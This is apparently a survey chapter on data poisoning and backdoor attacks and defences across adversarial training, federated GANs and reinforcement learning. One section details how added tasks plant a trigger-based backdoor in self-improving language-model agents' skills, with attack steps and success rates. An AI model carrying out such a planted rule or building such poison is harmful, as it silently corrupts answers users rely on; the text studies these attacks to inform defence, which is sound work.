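A backdoor needs much less poisoned data. In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) put a small sticker in the corner of 5% of the training pictures, all correctly labelled and from one target class. They trained one network normally and another adversarially. They defined the backdoor success rate as the share of test pictures with the sticker that the network wrongly assigns to the target class.

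| Dataset | Training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | Normal | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normal | 90% | 0% | 64.1% |
| | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Normal | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data poisoned, the backdoor worked 88.9% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 15.2% after normal training. Weng and colleagues explain that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that small perturbations can't erase. A solid sticker is such a feature, and it always appears with the target label.

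The proposed remedy, neural cleansing, is applied after training. It estimates what the trigger looks like, then retrains the network to ignore it. This cut the backdoor's success rate on the hardened CIFAR-10 network from 99.9% to 0%. For a more complex trigger, it worked better on the hardened network than on a normal one.

The paper's title suggests a general trade-off, but its NeurIPS meta-review (2020) favoured a narrower reading, that robust models use different features and so more readily pick up triggers that match the label. Later results support the narrower reading. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* that the outcome depends on the type and size of the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10, raising the limit on pixel changes during training made a sticker backdoor stronger up to a limit of 12/255, but at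 16/255 the backdoor's success rate fell to almost 0% and normal accuracy fell to about 70%.

An inner opponent that shifted pixels around instead of changing their values did better. It distorted the sticker, and backdoor success was close to 0% at about 85% accuracy. This didn't work on triggers spread thinly over the whole picture, but changing pixel values did. Gao and colleagues therefore combined the two methods for cases where the developer doesn't know the trigger. The combination needs no clean data and brought the success rate of most backdoors they tested on CIFAR-10 below 10%, although it worked less well when 5–10% of the data carried a sticker.

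Other results on adversarial training as a defence against backdoors are mixed. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), adversarial training kept the backdoor success rate between 0% and 5% for every share of corrupted data tested, compared with 100% under normal training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes a backdoor called Grond whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation, and adversarial training didn't reduce its success on any of three architectures. Adversarial training therefore shouldn't be counted as a defence against backdoors without testing it on several kinds of trigger.

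### Poisoned task pools for self-improving agents

Some language-model agents improve without changing their weights. A "solver" model attempts a pool of tasks, and an "evolver" model reads the record of what worked. The evolver writes the lessons into skills, which are instructions the solver uses on later tasks. The tasks may come from users or public sources.

*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) studies an attacker who can only add tasks to this pool. The attacker writes the instructions and reference answer for each added task, knows how the improvement method works, and can see the clean pool and some validation tasks. They have no access to the victim's models, skills, records or test tasks.

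In one example, the trigger is an audit reference in the caption of a table:

1. The attacker takes ordinary table questions, adds the reference to each caption, and adds an instruction to perform a "final advance" whenever it appears, which means adding 1 to a numerical answer. The reference answers include the extra 1.
2. The solver follows the instruction, and its answers count as correct.
3. The evolver sees a step that led to correct answers and writes it into a skill.
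4. Later, a test question arrives with the audit reference but no instruction. The solver works out 11 + 13 = 24, applies the skill and answers 25.

The attacker's language model rewrites the instruction over five rounds, testing each version on a private copy of the agent. In one case, the evolver had often left the rule out of the skills because it didn't affect whether answers were correct. After the attacker's model reworded the rule as a normal step in reading a table, it entered the skills in 80% of test runs, up from 40%.

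Lin and colleagues added 20 poisoned tasks to pools of 40 or 50, so the attacker supplied about 30% of the final pool. That share is plausible for a small system but high for a large public one. They tested four improvement methods on three sets of tasks, with Kimi-K2.5 as the victim. When the attack aimed to add unwanted output to a correct answer, that output appeared in an average of 79.6% of the test tasks with the trigger, and in at least 59.3% for every combination of method and task set. When the attacker's private copy ran on a different language model from the victim's, the average was 84.6% across the settings they tried, so the attacker doesn't need to know which model the victim uses.

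Wrong answers were harder to cause. Here the success rate is the share of questions that the agent answers correctly without the trigger but wrongly with it. With an improvement method called A-Evolve, the rate was 80.0% for Kimi-K2.5 and 54.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With another method, Trace2Skill, it was 34.0% for Kimi-K2.5.

Lin and colleagues tested no defence designed for this attack. The closest thing was a check in SkillOpt, one of the four methods, that accepts a new skill only if the score on held-out tasks doesn't fall. The check sometimes rejected the malicious rule, but the attack still succeeded 66.7–100% of the time, unsurprisingly, because held-out tasks without the trigger don't set off the backdoor.

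In this loop, the solver and the evolver both work towards better answers and neither gains from the other's failure, so it isn't a contest in the sense of co-training. It would become one if a third model wrote the tasks and was rewarded whenever the solver failed. As in self-play, the system learns from its own behaviour in situations that someone else may have set up.

### What to check, and what it costs

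**Provenance** means recording where each sample or task came from, and limiting how much any one source can supply. It works best against attacks that need a large share of the data. Tao and colleagues' poison had almost no effect when 80% of the pictures were clean. Accuracy under a standard attack was 50.56%, compared with 50.63% for fully clean data. But discarding suspect data can do more harm than keeping it. When only 20% of the pictures were clean, training on everything gave 43.66%, while training on the clean part alone gave 37.99%. Provenance also doesn't help when the attack comes from a trusted source, such as an insider or someone who has broken into the training system. Ding and colleagues consider both cases. One possible sign of poisoning is an unusual phrase or object that keeps appearing in material from a single source.

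**Outlier filters** look for samples that produce unusual activity inside a network. Weng and colleagues tested two, and gave both an advantage by supplying the target class or specifying which group of samples to remove. With adversarial training, only about half of the samples removed were poisoned when the data contained 5% poison, and about a tenth when it contained 1%. Ding and colleagues tried a similar filter against their own attack. It split the training data into two groups, each containing about half of the poison. They add that such filters need a lot of memory for generative models, for example 40 GB for 800 pairs. A developer can't directly see when a filter fails, because the real poison isn't labelled, but one way to check is to plant some harmless poison and count how much of it the filter finds.

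**Held-out clean data** takes effort to collect and verify, and it has to come from a separate source. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) found that stronger poison lowers robust accuracy while narrowing the gap between training and test results on the poisoned data. Results on a test set split from the same pool would therefore look reassuring. The warning sign is that normal accuracy rises while accuracy under attack, measured on the separate clean set, falls. Clean data won't reveal a backdoor unless the tests include the trigger.

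**A larger perturbation budget** is an option only in adversarial training. On Tao and colleagues' poisoned pictures, increasing the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 48.63%, slightly above the figure for clean data with the usual budget. Normal accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%, and finding the right budget takes several training runs. Of the alternatives they tried that need less compute, blurring the pictures worked best, but it reached only 40.07% under AutoAttack.

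The new budget may also help an attacker who uses stickers. Gao and colleagues' sticker backdoor still worked every time at a budget of 12/255 and almost disappeared at 16/255, and the new budget lies between the two. Anyone who raises the budget should therefore test again with stickers as well as with small perturbations. An unexpectedly high training loss under attack is another reason to inspect the data, since *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* found that this loss rose with the amount of corrupted data. A low loss is weak evidence that the data is clean, because Tao and colleagues' poison works by making the pictures easier to classify.

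## Accepting outside participants in the training of a GAN

A developer can only screen training data they can see, and in federated training the participants keep their data to themselves. Hospitals are the usual example. Privacy rules often stop them from pooling patients' scans, so they train a shared model without exchanging any. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, describe a round of this training in three steps:

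1. The server sends the current shared model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains it on their own data and sends back the new parameters.
3. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to participants with more data, and the next round starts.

The server receives millions of numbers that don't directly show which pictures a participant used or whether the labels were right. Some systems also use secure aggregation, in which participants mask their updates cryptographically so that the server can recover only the sum. This keeps honest participants' updates private from the server, but it also hides malicious ones.

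Accepting outside participants in GAN training also requires deciding which network they share. In *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2022) had participants share only the generator. Each participant kept their own discriminator, because it trains directly on private images and its parameters could leak them. The server therefore cannot inspect the discriminators.

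### Reconstructing other participants' data

A participant can also set up a contest where the developer never planned one. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, attacked an ordinary shared classifier by secretly training a generator against it. Suppose that the victim has pictures of handwritten 3s, and the attacker has none but wants to know what they look like:

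1. The attacker downloads the shared classifier and trains a generator to make pictures that the classifier labels "3".
2. The attacker adds these fakes to their own training data under a made-up label, say "class 11", trains the classifier on them and uploads the result.
3. The victim downloads the new shared model, which now tends to put 3-like pictures in class 11. To get real 3s right again, the victim's training has to pick up finer details that separate them from the fakes.
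4. Those details enter the shared model, and the attacker trains the generator against it again.

The victim unknowingly trains the discriminator. The attack also works without the mislabelling, but Hitaj and colleagues got much clearer pictures with it.

Hitaj and colleagues tried the attack on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people. In one test, 40 honest participants each held the pictures of one person, and the attacker had no data. The attacker's generator still produced a recognizable likeness of the chosen victim's face. With digits, the attack worked even when participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters. Hitaj and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and gave no success rate. They noticed that the generator began to produce good results once the shared model was about 80% accurate.

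Secure aggregation doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker only needs the shared model, which every participant receives. Hitaj and colleagues argue that record-level differential privacy doesn't stop it either. This technique adds noise so that the trained model hardly depends on whether any single record was in the data. But the attacker's generator makes a new picture typical of the class rather than recovering a single record, and if the class consists of photographs of Alice, a typical picture looks like Alice. The harm depends on the class. A generic medical record may reveal nothing of interest, but if all the generated patients have cancer, the attacker has learned something about the real ones.

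The experiment supports this argument less well than it first seems to. The attack succeeded with privacy budgets of 10 and 100 per parameter (a smaller budget means more noise). At a budget of 0.01 it failed, but the shared model learned nothing either. Hitaj and colleagues concede that the large budgets, which they took from an earlier system, may offer little protection. They report no results between 0.01 and 10, where a useful compromise might lie. They expect that applying differential privacy to whole participants, rather than single records, would stop the attack, but in 2017 they didn't see how to build such a system.

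Zhu and colleagues later tested nine privacy attacks on federated training and concluded that such attacks are harder than reported. Eight of the nine require a malicious server, and the ninth is the attack by Hitaj and colleagues. With ten participants, it produced recognizable images of the digit 3 after three rounds. With 100 participants, each holding less data, the images were worse but still recognizable. On CIFAR-10, whose images are harder to imitate than digits, it produced nothing useful in 30 rounds, although Zhu and colleagues hadn't tuned it for that dataset.

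One practical objection to the attack is that its made-up class needs an extra output on the shared model, which participants can't normally add. In the original set-up, participants declare their labels in advance, so an attacker can register "class 11" as if it were their own. Whoever runs the training can prevent this by fixing the list of classes. The attacker could then use only the weaker attack, which involves no mislabelling, or perhaps one that hides the fakes under an existing label.

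The fakes can do harm even if the attacker learns little from them. *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that a version of the attack poisoned local training in later rounds and so affected the shared model.

### Flipping labels in a conditional GAN

A conditional GAN takes a label along with the latent vector, so a user can ask for a "2" or a "dog". *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies participants who want to corrupt one of these labels. For example, they might relabel their 3s (the source class) as 2s (the target class) so that the shared generator draws 3s when someone asks for a 2. The attackers can also give the relabelled pictures extra weight, but otherwise they train as the honest participants do.

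The poisoning strength β is the share of wrong pictures among everything labelled as the target class:

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_s}{\Pi_t + \alpha\, p\, r\, \Pi_s}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of malicious participants, $p$ is the share of their source pictures that they relabel, $r$ is the extra weight, and $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ are the shares of the source and target classes in the data. If the two classes are the same size, $\Pi_s$ and $\Pi_t$ cancel out. When 20% of participants relabel every 3 as a 2, β is 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, so one in six pictures labeled "2" is really a 3. With fivefold weighting, β is 1/2.

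(The last figure is a little too high. In Shah and Ghosh's algorithm, each participant divides the loss by the total weight, so extra weight on the 3s comes at the expense of that participant's other pictures. With ten equal classes, this gives a β of about 0.43.)

Shah and Ghosh assume that the poisoned generator learns the mixture $\tilde{P}_t = (1-\beta)P_t + \beta P_s$, where $P_s$ and $P_t$ are the true distributions of the two classes. They measure differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Their first lemma describes the damage:

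$$KL(P_s \| \tilde{P}_t) = KL(P_s \| P_t) - \beta\, \chi^2(P_s \| P_t) + O(\beta^2)$$

The second describes how far the generator's "2"s move away from real 2s:

$$KL(P_t \| \tilde{P}_t) = \frac{\beta^2}{2}\, \chi^2(P_s \| P_t) + O(\beta^3)$$

In both, $\chi^2$ is another measure of how different the two classes are. For small β, the "2"s approach the 3s in proportion to β, but move away from real 2s only in proportion to β². The divergence from real 2s is at its minimum of 0 when β is 0, so its slope there is 0 and it barely rises at first. Shah and Ghosh conclude that a weak attack does damage long before anyone can easily detect it.

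The experiments tested this with 50 participants on three datasets. The table shows the results without extra weighting for FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. The last column shows a purely quadratic increase that ends at the same value.

| Malicious participants | β | Divergence from source class | Divergence from true target class | Quadratic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
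| 0 | 0 | 220.99 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 222.87 | 39.87 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.167 | 223.43 | 22.97 | 9.1 |
| 15 | 0.231 | 192.85 | 30.88 | 17.5 |
| 25 | 0.333 | 155.72 | 39.89 | 36.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 141.67 | 82.09 | 82.1 |

Shah and Ghosh see close agreement with the theory, but the table fits it poorly where β is small, which is where the lemmas apply. With five malicious participants, the divergence from the true class jumps from 0.38 to 39.87, almost half its final value, then falls to 22.97 as the attack gets stronger. Meanwhile the "2"s haven't moved any closer to the 3s, so in these measurements the warning sign appears before the damage. The same jump and fall occur on the other two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

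The 0.38 may come from comparing the clean generator with itself, in which case any newly trained generator might show a jump, poisoned or not. A second clean training run would help settle this, but the tables don't include one. The mixture assumption may also not hold, since averaging networks' parameters doesn't necessarily mix their behaviour. If β captured everything that matters, weighted and unweighted attacks with the same β would have similar effects, but at a β of 0.5, the divergence from the true class is 38.40 with fivefold weighting and 82.09 without.

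With ten malicious participants and fivefold weighting, the FID, a measure of picture quality, worsened only from 28.4 to 28.8 over all FEMNIST classes, but from 31.7 to 56.1 for the target class. A defender who checked only overall quality would probably miss the attack, but could find it by checking each class. Shah and Ghosh tested no defence, and their server averages whatever it receives.

### Ruining the generator with a patch

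In Jin and Li's attack, the malicious participant puts a small patch in the corner of every training picture and leaves the labels unchanged. Four simulated hospitals, one of them malicious, trained a GAN on skin photographs or chest X-rays. The smallest patch was 16 by 16 pixels in a 256-by-256 picture, about 0.4% of the area.

The patch alone lets the malicious hospital's discriminator separate real pictures from generated ones too early in training, so it gives every fake a score near 0. The generator then gets almost no useful signal, as in the early stages of GAN training described by Goodfellow and colleagues. The generator's loss stays high and its training goes wrong, and averaging spreads the damage to the other hospitals.

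This attack is closer to sabotage than to a backdoor, as Jin and Li call it, because the shared generator produces bad pictures without needing a trigger after release. They measured the damage with LPIPS, a distance between pictures meant to match human perception, where lower is better. A 32-by-32 patch raised it from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.37 to 0.62 for normal chest X-rays.

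Their defence, FedDetect, uses the high loss as a warning sign:

1. After ten warm-up rounds, each participant reports their generator's loss along with its parameters.
2. The server runs an isolation forest on the losses. This method splits the values at random many times and flags those that end up alone after only a few splits.
3. If the forest flags fewer than half of the participants, the server adds 1 to each flagged participant's count $c$ and multiplies their weight in the average by $d^c$. Jin and Li set $d$ to 0.9 for skin photographs and 0.8 for X-rays.
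4. The server rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages the generators.

The penalty grows quickly. If the server flags one of four participants five times, it multiplies that participant's weight by $0.9^{1+2+3+4+5}$, or about 0.21, and the participant's share of the average falls from 25% to about 6%. After ten flags, the share is 0.1%.

The next table gives the average LPIPS over the three patch sizes and both classes in each dataset.

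| Defence | Skin photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Retraining the finished generator on clean pictures | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flipping or rotating the training pictures | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Robust aggregation | 1.00 | 0.79 |

FedDetect came close to the clean GAN, which scored 0.67–0.74 on skin photographs and 0.37–0.42 on X-rays. Individual scores are less reliable. In one case, retraining scored better than the clean GAN (0.57 against 0.74), even though the pictures were visibly worse. Jin and Li therefore also used the generated pictures to train a classifier for skin lesions. The classifier was 73% accurate with 500 real pictures per class, and 80% accurate after they added 1,000 generated pictures per class from the GAN protected by FedDetect.

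The test favoured FedDetect in two ways. Jin and Li divided the data evenly and at random, so the honest hospitals had similar losses. They also assumed that trusted software on each participant's machine reports the true loss. Without that software, an attacker could report a normal loss.

### Defences when honest participants differ

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme values can't move far. If four participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 for some parameter, the mean is 3.0 but the median is 1.05. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) describes two other common rules: the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging, and Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the majority. ("Byzantine" is the usual term for participants who are malicious or faulty.) These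 rules need little computation and no clean data.

Robust aggregation rules, such as taking the median of the participants' updates, work best when honest updates are similar. Suppose three hospitals rarely see a certain disease and a fourth specializes in it. If they send updates of 0, 0, 0 and 1 for a parameter that matters for this disease, the median is 0. The rule discards the specialist's update as it would an attacker's, and the shared generator may never learn to produce images of the disease.

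A better aggregation rule can't remove this problem entirely. Zafar and colleagues cite a lower bound of $\varepsilon\rho^2$ on the expected squared error of robust aggregation, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of malicious participants and $\rho$ bounds the distance between honest updates. Doubling $\rho$ quadruples this lower bound. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that robustness is impossible if honest participants' data can differ without limit. The method in *LEAN* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that all participants are honest, so it doesn't have to distinguish attackers from unusual participants.

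Raggio, Bucher and colleagues (2026), in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation*, tested the median on a network that turns MRI scans into CT scans. The network isn't a GAN, but its four training centres used different scanners and settings. When one centre trained on heavily corrupted scans, ordinary averaging made the shared model useless, while the median restored nearly normal quality in most cases. The median helped less consistently with light corruption, perhaps because a little noise looks like the normal differences between centres. An attacker who stays within those differences could lower quality without standing out.

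One way to make honest updates more alike before combining them is nearest-neighbour mixing, which blends each update with those most similar to it. According to *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025), it makes most robust rules optimal for participants with different data. The lower bound still applies, and the result concerns federated learning in general rather than GANs. The rule that did so badly in Jin and Li's comparison works differently from the median and Krum. It reverses the update for parameters on which participants disagree about the direction of change, so its result is little evidence of how the other two would perform.

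Outlier detection on losses uses a signal specific to GANs, and the server needs only one extra number per participant. But a hospital with an unusual scanner or rare cases may also have an unusual loss. FedDetect's counts never go down, so ten false alarms spread over 200 rounds would exclude an honest hospital almost as completely as ten correct ones would exclude an attacker. False alarms are common in related systems. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in federated classifiers whose participants had different data. The nearest comparably effective defence wrongly flagged 31–32% of honest participants, compared with under 10% for the paper's own method. Before relying on FedDetect, a developer should run it with only honest participants and count how often it flags each one.

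FedDetect may also miss label flipping. A relabelled image of a 3 is an ordinary picture with no patch for the discriminator to learn, so the attacker's loss could look normal. Neither Jin and Li nor Shah and Ghosh tested FedDetect against this attack.

The most direct way to look for flipped labels is to check the generated samples class by class. For the 62 classes of FEMNIST, a defender who only wants to know whether a class has changed can compute one FID per class, which takes 62 comparisons. Shah and Ghosh doubt that checking by class is practical because the attacker can choose any source and target, which gives 3,782 ordered pairs, but this defender doesn't need to guess the source.

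The harder part is getting real pictures to compare with the generated ones. The server has none of the participants' data, and a small reference set from one hospital may differ from the shared generator's output because the other hospitals have different patients. For a rare class, the attacker could be the only participant with real examples. Shah and Ghosh don't report how much the FID of a single class varies between clean training runs, so it isn't clear how large an increase should raise an alarm.

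Zafar and colleagues test updates to a classifier without reference data, using much the same construction as Hitaj and colleagues' attack. The server trains a generator against the shared classifier, then tests each participant's update on the generated samples. This is hard to apply to a federated GAN, where the generator itself is under suspicion.

Class-by-class checks have a practical advantage over the other two defences because they need only the shared generator. The server can't take a median of the updates or reduce one participant's weight if secure aggregation reveals only their sum. Raggio and colleagues found that secure aggregation cut the success of a membership inference attack to roughly chance level, which is a good reason to keep it, but it doesn't protect against poisoning. A server that uses it can still notice that the "2"s have started to look like 3s. To find out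 who is responsible, it would have to go back to an earlier generator and repeat some of the training without certain participants.

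## Choosing opponents for a reinforcement learner

An outside opponent in reinforcement learning can influence what the agent learns, because the opponent's moves affect the agent's rewards. This risk remains even though receiving only moves seems safer than receiving parameters from an outside participant, as the server does in federated training.

### A trigger made of moves

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, showed that an opponent's moves can set off a backdoor. Their attacker isn't the training opponent, though. It is whoever trains the agent, either because a user outsourced the job or because the user downloaded a finished policy. The attack (usually written BackdooRL) has three steps:

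1. The attacker trains a policy to lose fast, by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a small penalty for every time step.
2. They combine it with a normal winning policy under a simple rule: switch to losing once the opponent makes the trigger moves. They then record games played by the combined agent.
3. They train a single network to imitate the recordings.

The last step hides the rule by spreading it over a network's parameters. A user could spot an if-then branch in the agent's code, but not this. The network is an LSTM, which carries a memory of earlier observations. This memory fades, so the agent has to lose before the trigger fades from it. The losing policies failed in 12–51% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing.

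Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four contests between simulated robots, with standing still as the trigger.

| Game | Clean agent's win rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged "ants") | 51.0% | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.4% | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.5% | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 35.5% | 28.1% | 10.9% |

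The trigger lowered the victim's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the attacker didn't always win instead. In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, where the drop was largest, the victim also lost less often (20.8% of games, down from 52.2%) because 69.3% of games ended in a tie.

### An opponent that loses on purpose

In Liu and colleagues' attack, called SCAB (for "supply-chain backdoor"), the attacker supplies only the training opponent. It has three components, all trained in advance:

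- A normal policy, the best of ten that the attacker trained against each other.
- A losing policy, trained to give points away to any player. In Pong it avoids the ball, in Boxing it moves its head into the other player's fist, and in Surround it steers into the nearest wall.
- A detector, a small image network that works out the victim's last move from what the opponent sees. If the victim's paddle has just gone up, for example, the move was "up". It was over 99.5% accurate in every game.

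The opponent switches between four states:

1. **Winning.** It plays normally. At each step there is a small chance, 3% in the main experiments, that it moves on to the next state.
2. **Triggering.** It makes the trigger moves, which here means doing nothing for four steps.
3. **Observing.** It plays normally while the detector checks whether the victim gives the desired response, which is also to do nothing for four steps. After the first wrong move, the opponent returns to Winning.
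4. **Rewarding.** If the response was right, it loses on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Then it returns to Winning.

A made-up rally in Pong shows why this works. Winning the point counts as +1 and losing as −1. If the victim plays on, it wins 60% of the time, so its expected return is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it freezes for four steps, it normally wins only 30% of the time, for an expected return of −0.4. But when the victim freezes after the trigger, the malicious opponent misses the ball on purpose, so the victim wins 95% of the time and its expected return rises to 0.9.

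| Situation | Play on | Freeze |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Trigger during training | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Trigger after release | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Reinforcement-learning algorithms estimate such returns and move the policy towards the action with the highest estimated return. The victim therefore learns to freeze after the trigger and to play on otherwise. Its estimates are correct for the opponent it trained with, but after release, an opponent who knows the trigger has no reason to miss the ball, and the victim loses 0.6 points each time the trigger succeeds. As in the repeated games discussed earlier, the attacker gives up some reward while the victim is learning and gains from it later.

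Liu and colleagues trained victims with two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, each with either an LSTM or a CNN, an image network that takes only the last ten frames as input. The table shows the PPO results. Trigger success is the share of randomly timed triggers that set off the backdoor, averaged over 1,000 games. The last two columns give the victim's average return when a later opponent uses 10% or 30% of its steps for triggers and a separate small network chooses when.

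| Game | Network | Trigger success | Return, no triggers | Return, 10% | Return, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | CNN | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| | LSTM | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | CNN | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| | LSTM | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | CNN | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| | LSTM | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The paper's headline figures, a success rate above 90% and a fall in returns of over 80% (from 82.6 to 13.1), come from Boxing with an LSTM. To cause that fall, the opponent had to stand still for 30% of the game, which a human observer would probably notice. When it stood still for 10% of the game, the return fell by only 18%. LSTMs were more vulnerable than CNNs in every game, probably because the reward comes some time after the trigger and a network with a longer memory connects the two more easily.

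Liu and colleagues judged that SCAB performed about as well as BackdooRL and TrojDRL, the coloured-block attack mentioned earlier. In Boxing with an LSTM, BackdooRL's triggers succeeded 93.6% of the time, barely more often than SCAB's, even though BackdooRL's attacker builds the victim's policy directly.

The paper also describes the attack as corrupting only 3% of the data, but in its pseudo-code, 3% is the chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play. Each trigger lasts four steps, so trigger moves would make up about a tenth of the opponent's play.

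The attack is also easier to notice than Liu and colleagues suggest. They found no noticeable differences between clean and attacked training when they compared them across the three games at a trigger chance of 1%. But even at 1%, the average game of Surround grew from 1,241 to 1,837 steps, far outside the margins of error. At 3%, the Pong CNN's return without any triggers was 15.3, compared with 18.9 for a cleanly trained agent. A developer could notice such differences, but only by comparing against a clean training run.

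The attack also works on teammates, with the opponent replaced by a partner that plays badly whenever the victim fails to give the desired response. In a cooperative version of volleyball Pong, 41.7% of triggers succeeded.

### Searching a trained agent for triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor can train another opponent to look for it. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, do this without access to the suspect agent's parameters. They only need to play against it and see its rewards. The agent stays frozen, and each attempt has two phases:

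1. **Performing.** The search opponent makes 10 moves against a humanoid or 40 against an ant. It earns whatever the agent loses.
2. **Observing.** It then stands still for 50 steps, because a triggered agent takes a while to fail. If the humanoid falls over, or the ant loses an unusual amount of reward, the search opponent receives a large bonus, and otherwise a large penalty.

Over many attempts, the search opponent learns moves that make the agent fail. Guo and colleagues repeat the search from different random starting conditions and flag the agent if any search finds a trigger.

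In each game, the researchers tested 50 agents with BackdooRL-style backdoors and 50 clean ones, and classified all of them correctly. Individual searches were much less reliable. In the hardest cases, a search found a trigger from only 11.6% of starting conditions for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. If searches succeed independently, a developer needs 38 of them at the 11.6% rate for a 99% chance of finding the trigger.

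The repair step uses the games in which the discovered triggers made the agent fail. It replaces the agent's bad moves with ones that lead to a higher return, then trains the agent to imitate both the corrected games and normal ones. The discovered triggers often differ from the real one. But the repaired agents won more often against the real trigger than agents retrained only on normal games, by at least 3% in every contest.

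*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) retested the PolicyCleanse search with up to 1,000 games per starting condition. The search found a trigger from about 60% of starting conditions for both ants and humanoids. For ants, random moves worked about as well (58.6%). The new method in *Plan2Cleanse* tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and extends the ones that hurt the agent most. It succeeded from 94.6% of starting conditions for ants and 99.7% for humanoids. The gap was widest in a simulated mobile-phone network with backdoors that rarely respond to their trigger, where the rates were 73.5% for the new method and 12.1% for PolicyCleanse. Neither method found triggers in clean agents.

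Chen and colleagues' method checks for known triggers during play and uses the simulator to choose a safer move, instead of retraining the agent. With humanoids, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. With ants, PolicyCleanse did better, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3%.

In the tested games, both searches depend on the trigger causing a visible failure or loss of reward. Guo and colleagues tried an attacker who knows this and makes the triggered agent fail more slowly. The backdoor then escaped detection in all four games but worked less well. In three of them, the victim did almost as well as it did without the trigger.

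SCAB could be harder for PolicyCleanse to detect because its victim freezes for only four steps and then plays normally, so it might lose only one point, or none, each time it is triggered. In games where PolicyCleanse needs a threshold for an unusual loss, as it does with ants, it sets the threshold by playing the suspect agent against an opponent that does nothing. Doing nothing is also SCAB's trigger, so the baseline for normal behaviour could already include the backdoor. *PolicyCleanse* is older than SCAB, and Chen and colleagues cite the attack but don't test it.

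Other detectors use the agent's moves instead of its rewards. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, build a statistical model of the agent's behaviour in 20,000 clean games, then flag steps during play that don't fit it. They score detectors by how often a backdoored step looks more suspicious than a normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On BackdooRL, their method scored 0.859 and PolicyCleanse 0.718. When the attacker left the backdoor as an explicit if-then rule, their method scored 0.878, but PolicyCleanse fell to 0.503. PolicyCleanse may have done worse because an explicit rule needs the exact trigger, whereas a trained network also reacts to similar moves, which are easier to find.

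In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that a backdoor shifts an agent's action probabilities even when no trigger is present. SCAB would be a good test of this claim because Liu and colleagues found that their victim's mix of moves closely resembled a normal player's.

### Training only against one's own copies

The simplest way to avoid downloading a malicious opponent is to train the agent only against copies of itself. This pure self-play rules out SCAB in its tested form, although the agent may still cycle through the same strategies or lose to an opponent trained to beat it. Self-play doesn't help if the agent itself was downloaded with a backdoor like BackdooRL's, which would already be in its parameters.

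It also doesn't protect against tampering with the game software. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, studied an attacker who deletes legal moves from the list the victim receives. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the attack learned to stop the victim from folding a jack, the worst card, when facing a bet, and from calling with a king, the best card. The attack program trains alongside the victim and is updated once every 500 games.

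In the main experiments, the tampering takes place both in training and in play. Kujur separated the two effects in Leduc poker, a slightly larger game:

| When the attacker removes moves | Victim's average reward per game |
|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in play | −0.58 |
| In continued training and in play | −2.65 |
| In training from scratch and in play | −2.71 |

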